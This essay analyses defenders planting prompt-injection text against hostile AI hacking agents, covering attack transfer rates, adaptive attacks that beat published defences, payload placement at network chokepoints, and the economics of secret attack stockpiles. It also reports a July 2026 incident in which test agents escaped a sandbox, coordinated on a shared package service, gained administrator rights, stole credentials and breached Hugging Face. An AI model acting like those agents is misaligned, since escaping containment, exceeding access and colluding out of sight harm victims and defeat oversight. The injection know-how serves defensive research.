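A defender who cannot practise on the agent's model has to hope that attacks developed on another model will transfer to it. Dziemian and colleagues tested this by rerunning 2,679 successful attacks from the competition on 15 models. Attacks that had beaten a resistant model transferred well. The 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44 to 81 per cent of the time on each of the other models. But attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, succeeded 1 per cent of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and never on Opus 4.5.

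A defender should therefore develop its payloads on the most resistant model it can query, even though each success there takes more attempts. The figures may somewhat overstate how well attacks transfer between models, because 44 attacks is a small sample and participants could reuse on one model an idea that had worked on another. Many attacks also failed when the researchers reran them on the same model they had originally beaten. This is a bigger problem for a defender than for a competition participant, who can try again, because an agent may read a planted file only once.

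Some attacks are nearly universal. The researchers found 63 nearly identical texts that together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. All of them told the agent it was in a simulation and offered it a fake control panel. The participants had to adapt each text slightly to its scenario, which they could do because they knew what the agent was doing. A defender knows its own network well but can only guess at the agent's instructions.

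Yin and colleagues obtained a different kind of transfer by taking the attacking model they had trained against GPT-5.6-Terra and using it, without further training, on six models it had not been trained against.

| Target model | Success on one try | Success within ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 71.4% | 95.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B with SecOPD | 49.0% | 87.1% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 21.4% | 47.3% |
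| Muse Spark 1.2 | 14.2% | 35.5% |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 7.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.6% | 21.8% |

A standard injection from the research literature never worked on five of these models and worked 3.6 per cent of the time on the Qwen model. The trained attacker did better because it wrote new text for each case, so its skill at writing attacks is what transferred. A defender could use such a model to write payloads for its own files. The attacker had only about four billion parameters and the researchers have released their code, so it looks like organisations other than intelligence agencies could do this too. However, the targets were agents doing shopping, coding and everyday office tasks, and none was a Claude model. An agent that expects traps in a hostile network might be harder to divert.

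Attackers can also fine-tune an open-weight model, training it further on their own data, and this might stop a payload developed on the original from working. The closest evidence comes from developers' updates to their own models. Yin and colleagues trained their attacker further on Muse Spark 1.2, which raised its success rate on one try to 61.9 per cent. It still succeeded 45.4 per cent of the time against version 1.3, which Meta had presented as more resistant to prompt injection. The attacker also beat the Qwen model in the table, which had been trained with a method called SecOPD to resist injections that adapt to it.

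Other updates made more difference. The competition's collected attacks worked 45 per cent of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16 per cent on Gemini 3 Pro. Neither team tested whether attacks developed on an open-weight model still work after the model is fine-tuned for hacking, as a criminal group might do. This fine-tuning would probably aim to improve the model's hacking and remove its refusals, so it might leave its weakness to planted text largely intact, but this is a guess.

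### Who adapts last

Whoever deploys an attacking agent can protect it with the same defences that companies use for their own agents. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 of these defences, most of which had stopped nearly all attacks in their designers' own evaluations. By adapting their attacks to each defence, the researchers got past most of the 12 more than 90 per cent of the time.

Two of the defences changed the prompt to keep the model's attention on its user's task, and their failure rate rose from as low as 1 per cent under standard attacks to over 95 per cent under adapted ones. The failure rate of Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, rose from 2 to 96 per cent. Under adapted attacks, three of the four filters that scan incoming text failed more than 90 per cent of the time, and the fourth failed 71 per cent of the time. More than 500 human testers also competed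 for $20,000 in prizes, and collectively they beat every challenge.

The agent's protections look weak, but a defender who plants text will find them harder to get past than the successful attackers did. Those attackers worked on each defence with feedback until they found a way through, whereas a defender usually has to write its payload before the agent arrives. If the agent's operator has already seen the payload, or one much like it, the defender is in the same position as someone using the standard attacks, which succeeded 1 or 2 per cent of the time.

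A defender can still adapt last in some situations. A live decoy such as AgentSnare writes its false records after seeing what the agent has looked for. A model's weights also stay fixed after release until its developer or operator retrains it, so in the meantime a defender can study the model and rewrite their own files as often as they like. The operator can add a filter just as quickly, but filters struggle with new text that looks ordinary. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, one injection that got past a filter read like an office memo about deleting a temporary tracking file. A filter strict enough to stop such text would also remove many of the real notes and instructions that an intruder needs to find its way around.

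The operator also has to notice that something went wrong. A reader commenting on *Prompt Injections for Defense* (Schneier, 2026), a blog post about Tracebit's study, predicted that the method would be short-lived because attackers would see their agents stop, check the logs and add filters. This is a serious objection to text that halts an agent, but it applies less to text that misleads one, since an operator who receives a convincing false report has no reason to check the logs. A rogue agent might not have an operator to check them.

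AI developers also adapt, and on a large scale. Gray Swan has turned its competition into a series, and Dziemian and colleagues shared the attacks on each company's models with that company. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model from the AI company Reflection, lists six rounds up to August 2026 and a new public bounty for injections against agents in commercial use. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. One type of attack, which inserts fake reasoning for the model to mistake for its own, worked more than 95 per cent of the time on GPT-5.1 but works less than 10 per cent of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. A defender who copies published attacks is therefore using text that the next models may already have been trained on.

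### How resistant current models are

Developers now report very low rates of successful prompt injection. OpenAI states that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct injections. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives figures from Anthropic's system card, or safety report, for Claude Opus 5, which was released in July 2026. No attack on the model's browser agent worked in 129 test scenarios. In a broader test by Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2 per cent of the time, compared with 5.5 per cent against Opus 4.8.

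These rates depend heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt worked 17.8 per cent of the time, and 78.6 per cent of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, 57.1 per cent had still succeeded by that point. Hacking agents work mostly through text commands, so their rates might be closer to those in the coding environment. However, their operators choose the harness and may leave out the safeguards that the developer uses in its own products.

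Test results also depend on the attacker. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol against GPT-Red, whose attacks had helped to train that model. Yin and colleagues used a different attacker against GPT-5.6-Terra, a related model, and hijacked it in 18.3 per cent of single attempts. The models and tests differ, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but Nasr and colleagues gave good reasons to distrust near-zero success rates for attacks that a model's developers already know.

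Agents doing security work can also be hijacked. Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of AI Now, a research institute, asked popular agents built by Anthropic and OpenAI to check untrusted code for security problems. Instructions hidden in the code made the agents run malicious commands on the user's machine, despite existing protections. An attacking agent faces much the same risk. AI Now blames the mixing of instructions and data described earlier, and argues that developers cannot fix it within the model. The experiment shows that hijacking is possible but not how often it would work. The researchers also knew which products they were attacking, which a defender facing an unknown agent would not.

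Low hijacking rates are also little guide to the other effects of planted text. Tracebit's results for Opus 4.8 showed that a model that is hard to hijack can still be easy to halt. But guardrails change between releases, so a passage that halts one version may need testing again on the next. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, Anthropic reported that the model rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but gave undesirable responses to harmful ones somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

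### Agents without guardrails

Schneier points out that context bombs work only on agents with guardrails, and he expects more attackers to run local models without them. He is right about attempts to halt an agent, because an operator who hosts an open-weight model avoids the provider's external filters and can use a version with the trained refusals removed.

An agent without guardrails can still be misled, as noted above, and probably hijacked too. Refusal training teaches a model to decline dangerous requests, while training against injection teaches it to keep to its task when the material it reads contains other instructions. Removing refusal training doesn't make a model more resistant to injection. Another reader of Schneier's post suggested that models without guardrails might be easier to subvert, and that a defender could get them to reveal their own secrets.

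Some indirect evidence supports this. Open-weight models are the easiest for operators to strip of guardrails, and they were often among the easiest to hijack. Attacks from the competition worked 53 per cent of the time on Qwen3 VL, compared with 2.5 per cent on Claude Opus 4.5, and the trained attacker succeeded against DeepSeek-v4-flash within ten tries in 95.4 per cent of cases. But the researchers tested these models as released. None of the experiments compared a model before and after its refusals were removed, so it is unknown whether the removal itself makes hijacking easier.

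An operator could also harden an open-weight model against injection while leaving out the refusals. Such a model might perform like Meta SecAlign and the SecOPD version of Qwen, which resisted standard attacks almost completely but gave way to stronger ones. Greater capability does not guarantee resistance either. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak correlation between a model's score on a test of scientific knowledge and its resistance to hijacking (*r* = −0.31 between score and attack success, not statistically significant). They attribute the differences in resistance mainly to how each developer trains its models. A very capable agent without guardrails could therefore be easy to divert, but a defender would have no simple way to tell in advance.

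### Number and variety

If a defender can't know which payload will work, it can plant several. Suppose it has 20, each of which works on 5 per cent of the agents that read it. If the payloads succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

or 64 per cent. This would be a good return on text that nearly always fails.

But the payloads are unlikely to be independent, because a model that resists one injection tends to resist others like it. Suppose instead that 70 per cent of agents resist all 20. For the average to remain 5 per cent, each payload must work on one in six of the remaining agents. The chance of at least one success is then

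0.3 × (1 − (5/6)²⁰) ≈ 0.29

or 29 per cent. More payloads of the same kind would hardly help, since even a thousand could not raise the figure above 30 per cent.

In real tests, repeated attacks have succeeded less often than they would if each try were independent. The attacker that Yin and colleagues trained beat GPT-6-Luna on 21.4 per cent of single tries. At that rate, ten independent tries would produce at least one success 91 per cent of the time, but the actual figure was 47.3 per cent. VentureBeat reported a 17.8 per cent success rate for single tries against Opus 4.6. At that rate, 200 independent tries would almost certainly produce a success, but more than a fifth of attacks still failed after 200 tries. These gaps arose partly because some tasks were harder to attack than others, so the tests don't show how resistance varies from one agent to the next.

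Using different kinds of payload helps the defender more than adding payloads of the same kind. Suppose the defender replaces ten of its payloads with ten of another kind, which work on a different 30 per cent of agents at the same one-in-six rate. Each payload still works on only 5 per cent of agents overall, but the chance of at least one success rises from 29 to about 50 per cent. The defender might combine passages that trigger guardrails with false security reports and disguised instructions, since an agent can resist one of these and still be open to another. Twenty rewordings of the same injection would be easier to write but would mostly fail against the same agents.

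Both calculations assume that the agent reads all 20 payloads and that one payload's failure doesn't change the others' chances of working. In practice, a clumsy injection could alert the agent, or its operator, to the others.

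## What network segregation and chokepoints add

A payload can only work on an agent that reads it. Ee and colleagues suggest using chokepoints to raise the chance that the agent reads the payload, which is *r* in the formula *P* = *r* × *w* × *d*. The experiments described so far hardly test this, because most were run on one machine, in one application or in one cloud account, with few internal boundaries to cross.

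### Chokepoints as cuts

One can draw a network as a graph whose points are machines, accounts and databases. A line joins two points if an intruder at one can reach the other, for instance by logging in with a stolen password. A cut is a set of points such that every route from the intruder's starting position to its target passes through at least one of them. A chokepoint is a cut small enough for the defender to cover with planted text, ideally a single point.

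Karl Menger proved in 1927 that the smallest cut has as many points as the largest number of routes that share no intermediate points. If three such routes but no more lead to a customer database, the defender needs text in at least three places, and three well-chosen places are enough. Segregation removes lines from the graph, which leaves fewer separate routes and therefore a smaller cut.

In a flat network, where every machine can contact every other, an intruder can go straight to its target, so the target is the only machine on every route. A company with such a network could still plant text in its customer database, but the text would take effect late, because the agent's first query might return real records along with it. A chokepoint further from the database would give the defender more time.

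The text also has to reach the model. An agent can send requests through a router without reading anything from it, and a script can copy a whole database without showing the contents to the model that wrote it. A log-in service, a file listing or an error message is a good place for a payload because it returns text to the agent.

### How classified networks are separated

Governments keep classified information on networks that are separate from the internet and from each other, often with a different network for each level of secrecy. There are three common ways to separate them.

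| Method | How data crosses | Where an intruding agent could read planted text |
|---|---|---|
| Air gap | There is no network connection, so people carry data across on drives or discs | On the drives, at the machine that imports them, or inside the network |
| Data diode | Hardware passes data in one direction only | On the receiving side, because the sender gets no reply |
| Cross-domain gateway | Software inspects each item and passes or rejects it | In the gateway's replies and records, and in the files it passes |

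An agent behind an air gap can't use a model outside the network. A diode that only lets data in has nearly the same effect, since an outside model could send commands but would never see the results. The attacker therefore has to bring a model into the network or use one that is already there. Ee and colleagues expect many operations to use small agents that run inside the network and may not depend on outside communication. Having to run the model inside the network rules out commercial models that run on the provider's servers and leaves mainly open-weight models, stolen ones and ones the attacker has trained. Defenders can practise on open-weight models in advance, so strict segregation may raise *w* as well as *r*.

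A gateway's filter might remove a payload. These filters typically accept only approved file types, check that each file has the expected structure, search for forbidden words such as secrecy markings, and rebuild documents to remove hidden material. Rebuilding would probably destroy a payload that relies on concealment, such as the formatting codes in Mantis. A false security report in plain English would be more likely to pass, because it contains no malware and need not contain forbidden words. A filter designed to catch prompt injections might stop it, although Nasr and colleagues got ordinary-looking text past several such filters.

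The defender runs the gateway, so it can avoid most of this by planting text on the inner side of the filter or in the gateway's own messages, such as a rejection notice. The filter is a bigger obstacle if the defender wants an intruder to carry a payload out of the network in a stolen document, because an outbound filter should block a convincing fake secret.

### What placement is worth

Suppose a flat network has 1,000 resources (files, records and machines), and the defender plants payloads in five of them. An agent reads 50 resources at random. It has a 95 per cent chance of missing any one payload, so the chance that it meets at least one is about

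1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23

or 23 per cent. Now suppose the defender divides the network and puts payloads at every permitted crossing on the way to the target. If 10 per cent of agents find some other way round, the remaining 90 per cent meet a payload. With payloads that work 30 per cent of the time, the chance of stopping or diverting an agent rises from about 7 per cent to 27 per cent.

These figures are invented. In this example, the segregated network does better as long as fewer than about 77 per cent of agents find a way round. The owner of the flat network could catch up by planting more text. With 45 payloads instead of five, an agent reading 50 random resources would again meet at least one about 90 per cent of the time. The 40 extra files would take little effort to make, but legitimate users might stumble on them, and the agent would see more than two payloads on average, which might make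 it suspicious.

The 10 per cent is the least certain figure. The agents that find a way round are probably the most capable, and may also be the ones the defender most needs to stop. If agents share what they learn, one agent's discovery could help all the others, and the proportion that avoids the crossings could rise quickly.

Segregation keeps some intruders out even without planted text. Suppose 100 agents attack the segregated network and the barrier alone stops 80 of them. If planted text stops 27 per cent of the remaining 20, it stops about five more. In the flat network, it would have stopped about seven of the 100. Segregation therefore makes planted text more effective against each agent that gets past the barrier, but leaves fewer agents for it to stop. None of the experiments described here compared a segregated network with and without planted text, which would be a fair test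 of Ee and colleagues' claim.

### Landmines and hunter/killer AI

Planted payloads stay in place, like landmines. In a footnote, Ee and colleagues suggest that a countermeasure that follows the agent wherever it goes might be possible with "hunter/killer AI", an idea from a paper by the research organisation RAND.

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers a far more extreme threat than a single network intrusion. His rogue AI has spread around the world, or is about to, and threatens human well-being and the survival of the US government. He considers only measures with global reach that the United States could take alone at short notice. Besides hunters, these include shutting down the internet and setting off nuclear weapons in space to damage electronics. He deliberately leaves out local measures such as dividing networks, so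 the paper doesn't compare hunters with chokepoints.

A hunter/killer AI would spread from system to system, find copies of the rogue AI and remove them. Vermeer gives it three minimum requirements: it must be able to break into systems and stay there; it must be able to disrupt, contain or eradicate an adversary that adapts; and it must remain under human control or share human aims. He thinks the first is realistic, since a rogue AI with the same skills would already exist. He suspects that the other two may be incompatible, because guardrails that keep the hunter under control might also make it too weak to defeat an opponent without them. But the hunter could use whole data centres, while the rogue AI would probably have to steal computing power from scattered devices. Vermeer thinks AI tools may be more promising than his other options, but calls them highly speculative.

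A hunter would solve the delivery problem, but it would still need an input that works on the agent. Ee and colleagues say that a hunter would remove the need to predict the agent's targets only if defenders paired it with effective adversarial inputs. In the formula, a hunter raises *r* and leaves *w* and *d* unchanged. It would also have to read material from machines that the rogue agent controls, so the agent could plant text there for the hunter to find.

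A program that hunts rogue agents has much less to do on the defender's own network. The defender already has administrator access, so the program wouldn't have to break in, and it could disconnect an infected machine without influencing the agent's model at all. Some defences fall between a fixed trap and a program that seeks out the agent. AgentSnare's decoys, for example, stay within one application, but their contents depend on what the agent looks for.

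### The July 2026 breach

In July 2026, AI agents escaped from a test environment at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had not authorised this and did not know it was happening, so the agents were rogue in the sense used here. The test environment was segregated and had very few ways out.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit a particular software flaw. Most of the agents involved in the breach used an internal research model trained to be highly persistent, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full hacking ability. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment without direct internet access, but could install software through Artifactory, a shared service that fetched packages from outside. Willison (2026) quotes Hugging Face's technical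 timeline, which describes this service as one of the main permitted routes to the internet. This made it close to a chokepoint between the agents and the internet.

According to OpenAI, agents in training runs were leaving notes for each other in Artifactory by mid-May, well before the breach, and had used it to reach the internet by 26 May. A month later, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over the service. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advised there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July the agents' heavy use of Artifactory crashed it. Staff rebuilt it and blocked the route to administrator rights, and testing resumed on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again the next day, less than two days after the rebuilt service went online.

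On 10 July one of the agents found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and shared them with the others. The next day an agent uploaded a dataset that exposed a Hugging Face server's settings, including credentials for the company's production systems. Within hours, agents were running commands on those systems. They went from a single worker process to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours. By 13 July they had run code on 41 production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions in two and a half days, according to The Decoder.

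Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI realised its own agents were responsible. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses a language model to sort through security signals, and a pattern in those signals revealed the breach. It closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. To reconstruct the attack, it first tried commercial models, but their guardrails blocked requests containing real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and finished in hours a job that would usually take days.

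Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs in response to an alert about unusual activity involving Artifactory. The following day, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials, and other evidence matched, so the companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, disabled 311 Artifactory repositories and eventually took Artifactory out of the test environment.

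Artifactory failed repeatedly as a barrier, but it did bring the agents to one place. On 9 July an agent took control of the machine hosting its sandbox and tried to reach the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls blocked it, so it went through Artifactory instead. A defender who plants text for agents to read would want them to behave this way.

The agents also read and acted on text that other agents had written there. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how agents turned Artifactory into a message board by creating folders whose names were messages. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. The tests involved at least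 tens of thousands of agents, most of which did not use the board.

That small share is less discouraging than it looks, because the text mostly reached agents that were stuck and looking for another way to succeed, which are the ones a defender would most want to reach. An agent looking for a way out has more reason to browse folder names than one that is only installing a package. OpenAI found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board.

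However, the messages came from similar agents and offered help with goals the readers already had. METR concluded that the attackers mainly wanted clues about how the test was scored, and that they joined in partly because they generally tend to help their peers. A defender's text would have to look like one of those messages. OpenAI ran Artifactory, so it could in principle have posted some itself. False instructions that fooled an important coordinator might have spread widely, since nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that originated with a single agent. But an agent that recognised the trap could have used the same board to warn the others.

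The breach also exposed a danger that Ee and colleagues don't discuss, which is that a chokepoint is valuable to an intruder. The agents gained administrator control of Artifactory several times. An intruder with that control can look for payloads, delete them and plant text for the defender's own agents to read. The agents also got Artifactory to store their software under the name of a trusted program, though OpenAI found no evidence that anything else ran it.

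OpenAI is now adding "deception-based tripwires" to its monitoring. A decoy credential in Artifactory might have revealed the agents' intentions earlier, but it would not have helped much unless somebody had been ready to act on the alert. OpenAI already had a warning in June and let the run continue.

### Routes missing from the map

A defender can only cover the routes it knows about. In 2008 a worm called Agent.btz reached classified US military networks that were separate from the internet. William Lynn, then the US deputy secretary of defence, wrote in 2010 that the infection began when a flash drive was inserted into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East. The worm copied itself onto other drives plugged into infected machines. The Pentagon temporarily banned flash drives and spent about 14 months removing the worm.

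Agent.btz was an ordinary program that couldn't read planted text, so the case isn't evidence of whether a payload would have worked. It does show that a map of network connections can miss a route between networks that people use every day. An AI agent that arrived the same way would not have encountered text planted at the gateways, but it might still have encountered text planted close to the information it was looking for.

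The Artifactory case was different because the agents broke through the gateway instead of bypassing it. An agent that exploits a flaw in a gateway still has to communicate with it and may read its messages, whereas an agent carried on a flash drive never contacts it. The 10 per cent in the earlier example covers only agents that bypass the gateway, so a gateway could be much less secure than that figure suggests and still be a good place for a payload.

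Some rogue agents would start inside the defender's network. US defence and intelligence agencies already run AI models on their own classified networks, and text at the outer boundary is useless against an agent that goes rogue inside one, because the agent doesn't have to cross that boundary. The right place for a cut depends on where the intruder starts, so the defender needs one that also separates the systems where the agent normally works from the things it should not reach. Internal divisions can provide this, as can a cut close around the target, which works against intruders from both inside and outside.

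For example, on 19 July OpenAI's agents stole access tokens from a machine inside OpenAI's network and used them to read 956 secrets from the company's secrets-management service. These actions played no part in the Hugging Face breach. The agents would have encountered a payload in that service whichever sandbox they had started from. But if an agent's normal job includes reading the target, even a chokepoint like this can't separate a rogue agent from one doing its work.

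### Agents that read everything

The same event suggests an objection to Ee and colleagues' emphasis on segregation. If agents list every secret they can find, the store of secrets becomes a chokepoint even in a flat network. Tracebit's agents nearly always found the decoy password for this reason. In the example of 1,000 resources, one payload in that store would then be enough, and segregation would add little to *r*.

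Hugging Face could also have put a false credential or security notice in its servers' settings, without dividing its network. The agents' dataset first made a server reveal those settings, which included live credentials, and other agents soon did the same. Each agent that entered this way could have seen the false credential or notice.

This is a good objection to the idea that only segregated networks have chokepoints, but it assumes that agents explore widely, and some don't. In Ghifiardi's trial, an agent with a working key never looked at the decoys nearby. An operator who wants to avoid detection can also tell an agent to read only what it needs. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that the agent in the July breach was mapping out what it could do and behaving somewhat cautiously, so an agent can explore widely and still show some caution.

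An agent can also collect secrets without its model reading them. It could write a program that downloads all 956, tests each one and reports only those that work. A canary would still raise an alert when the program touched it, but text meant to halt or mislead the model might never enter the model's context. Segregation helps against selective agents because even they have to use some crossing to reach their target. It doesn't prevent a program from keeping such text out of the model's context, unless the crossing requires a response that the model itself has to work out.

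### Friendly agents at the chokepoint

Legitimate agents also pass through chokepoints, so payloads planted there can harm the defender's own side. Suppose an organisation's agents pass a payload 10,000 times a day and it disrupts one passage in 1,000. It will interrupt ten legitimate jobs a day, or about 300 a month. If one hostile agent a month passes the same payload, which has a 30 per cent chance of stopping it, the organisation will have about 1,000 interrupted jobs for each intrusion it stops.

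Whether this is acceptable depends on the work. If restarting a job costs $20 in staff time, stopping an intrusion costs $20,000, which a bank might pay to avoid a $1 million loss. Interrupting an agent could do far too much harm if it is handling a hospital's records or supporting a military operation. A payload that misleads an agent is also more troublesome than one that halts it, because nobody may notice the mistake.

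A company that plants text to trigger an AI intruder's guardrails could also stop its own investigators, because their AI tools will read the same text when they examine what the intruder read. Hugging Face had a similar problem even though it had planted nothing. Commercial models refused to analyse its logs because of the attackers' commands in them, which slowed the defenders.

One reply is that a crossing can contain text that ordinary work never brings up. Agents could install a package through Artifactory without browsing the cache, so most routine jobs didn't see the folder names. A defender could also put payloads in database records that no normal query returns, or in error messages that appear only after a suspicious request. This misses some attacks, because a hostile agent that behaves exactly like a legitimate one won't see the text either.

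Defenders can also test payloads on their own agents, which is much easier than testing them on an unknown intruder. If a payload never misfires in 3,000 representative trials, the defender can be about 95 per cent confident that the true misfire rate is below one in 1,000. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a misfire. The defender would have to repeat these tests when it changed its models or gave its agents new kinds of work.

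Finally, the defender knows what its payloads say, so it can have its own agents' harnesses remove them before the model sees them. This would prevent most misfires, but an intruder that obtained the list of payloads could filter them out too. Removing the payloads also protects any of the organisation's own agents that go rogue, as does choosing text that affects only other organisations' models. The defender could stop removing the payloads when one of its agents behaved suspiciously, but if it still controlled that agent's harness, it could shut the agent down instead.

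## What a stockpile of secret attacks is worth

Ee and colleagues think an agency like the NSA could develop working attacks on AI models in advance and keep a secret stockpile of them for later use. Defenders who meet an unknown agent for a few minutes don't have time to search for an attack text that works, but they can use one they already have.

The attacks keep their value only while the other side doesn't know about them. Once an attack becomes public, or an operator finds it in an agent's logs, developers can train the next model to resist it and operators can write a filter for it. In the formula *P* = *r* × *w* × *d*, secrecy keeps *d*, the chance that the other side has not yet learned to block the payload, from falling.

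Researchers have measured how long a similar kind of secret lasts. For decades, governments and criminals have collected zero-day vulnerabilities, which are software flaws the maker has not yet fixed, and exploits, the programs that use those flaws to break in.

### How long software secrets last

RAND got access to records of more than 200 zero-day exploits that a private group of researchers built up between 2002 and 2016. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, found that an exploit lasted 6.9 years on average after someone in the group discovered the flaw. A quarter lasted less than 18 months, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. They looked for features that might predict a long life, such as the type of flaw or the kind of software, but none was statistically significant, so an owner can't easily choose exploits that will last.

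They also found that outsiders discovered and disclosed 5.7 per cent of the stockpiled flaws in a typical year. The figure was under 1 per cent over 90 days and 40 per cent over the whole 14 years.

A second study from the same year, *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017), found higher figures. It examined 2,679 serious flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. At least two parties had independently reported 12.7 per cent of all the flaws and 21.9 per cent of those in Android. The true rates are probably higher, because people have little reason to report a flaw once a fix is out, so the count mostly covers the short period before the fix.

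The two studies observed different people. Herr and his co-authors counted reports to software makers, often from people searching the same popular programs. The group in the RAND study searched privately, and Ablon and Bogart suggest that such groups look for different flaws with different methods. An agency's stockpile is probably more like the RAND collection. But Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* pointed out that RAND measured how often flaws become public, while critics of stockpiling worry more about rival agencies finding the same flaws and keeping them secret.

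Other estimates of lifetimes are much shorter than 6.9 years. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, Brown, of the exploit seller Exodus, said the average was closer to one year and the maximum three. Exploits that the RAND group had bought from outside suppliers lasted only 1.4 years on average. *Quantifying Vulnerability Lifespans for U.S. Marine Corps Joint Cyber Weapons* estimated averages of 126 days for flaws in desktop software and about three years for flaws in business network equipment and servers. Two choices shortened these last estimates: the paper counted only flaws that someone had found and fixed, which leaves out the longest-lived secrets, and it assumed that each flaw had entered the software with its latest major update.

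### AI-driven discovery

All these figures predate AI systems that could find flaws in bulk. *Cyber Superstorms*, an essay on AI and cyber risk, cites Mozilla's report that Claude Mythos Preview found 271 flaws in one Firefox release. Mozilla shipped 423 security fixes in April 2026, more than in the previous 14 months combined. Anyone with a stockpile of Firefox exploits may well have lost several that month.

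Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concluded from disclosure and exploitation statistics that AI is measurably changing the pace at which vulnerabilities are disclosed and exploited. Ofonagoro (2026) states a consequence in the title *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On*. The essay *Vulnerabilities and exploits* says that attackers would have nothing left to exploit if defenders found every flaw, but leaves open whether each new generation of models will instead keep finding more elaborate flaws. In that case stockpiles would not disappear, but their owners would have to refill them much more often.

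A stored exploit can also keep working for a while after others discover the flaw it uses, because finding a flaw doesn't fix it. When Anthropic announced that Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, more than 99 per cent of them were still unfixed. Even so, an agency that now expected its exploits to last 6.9 years would probably be disappointed.

An attack is also harder to keep secret if a hint is enough to reconstruct it. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, Schneier (2026) quotes a developer who knew only roughly what a flaw was about, but whose AI agents found an exploit before the public fix was available. If the same holds for attacks on AI models, an agency would have to hide the general idea behind a payload as well as its wording. An operator who heard that a certain kind of false document stops a certain model might be able to use its own agents to work out the rest.

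### When to use a secret

A secret attack may stop working whether its owner uses it now or waits. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) models this choice with two probabilities. Stealth, *S*, is the chance that an attack will still work in the next period if its owner uses it now. Persistence, written here as *L*, is the chance that it will still work then if its owner waits. Both depend on the target as well as the attack, since a careful target notices more attacks and fixes more vulnerabilities.

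In each period, say a year, the owner sees how much is at stake and uses the attack only if the stakes reach a chosen threshold. Let *q* be the chance that they do, and *G* the average gain when they do. A gain next year is worth a little less than the same gain now, by a factor *δ*. The value of the attack, *V*, is then

*V* = *q*(*G* + *δSV*) + (1 − *q*)*δLV*

The first part covers the periods when the owner uses the attack, gains *G*, and keeps whatever value survives. The second covers the periods when the owner waits. Because *V* appears on both sides, one can solve for it:

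*V* = *qG* / [1 − *δL* + *qδ*(*L* − *S*)]

The best threshold is the one that makes *V* largest. Axelrod and Iliev illustrate this with stakes set by a die roll, from 1 to 6, and *δ* = 0.9. If persistence is 10 per cent and stealth is 5 per cent, the owner should use the attack whatever the roll, because it will probably be useless next year anyway. If persistence is 100 per cent and stealth is 50 per cent, the owner should wait for a 4 or higher. Greater stealth lowers the threshold. With persistence at 80 per cent, the owner should wait for a 3 or higher if stealth is 10 per cent, but should always use the attack if stealth is also 80 per cent, because using it does not reduce its chance of surviving.

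The model fits some real decisions. Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, relied on four zero-day exploits, any of which might have been patched, so its persistence was probably low. It was designed to be hard to notice and escaped detection for 17 months. The stakes were also high. Under the model, all three conditions favoured using the worm quickly, as its owners apparently did. Axelrod and Iliev think China acted too soon in 2010, when it cut off exports of rare-earth minerals to press Japan over a detained fishing captain. China could have kept that power for years, but after it was used, Japan, the United States and others paid for mines elsewhere.

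The model also predicts that persistence falls when more people search for flaws. Owners then use their attacks sooner and for smaller gains, and each attack is worth less. Axelrod and Iliev were writing about the growing market for exploits, but AI-driven discovery should have the same effect.

### A weapon that the intruder sets off

In this model, the owner of a secret attack chooses when to use it, but a defender who plants a payload chooses only where and when to plant it. The first agent to read the payload sets it off. That agent may belong to a careless criminal who posed little danger, and the secret text is then in the criminal's logs.

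In the model, this is like having no threshold. If some agent reads the payload in every period, *q* is 1 and the formula shrinks to

*V* = *G* / (1 − *δS*)

Persistence, or how long an attack would last if it were kept hidden, doesn't affect the value of a payload that is always exposed to agents. That value depends on how well the payload survives being read. Persistence matters more for a payload that agents rarely reach.

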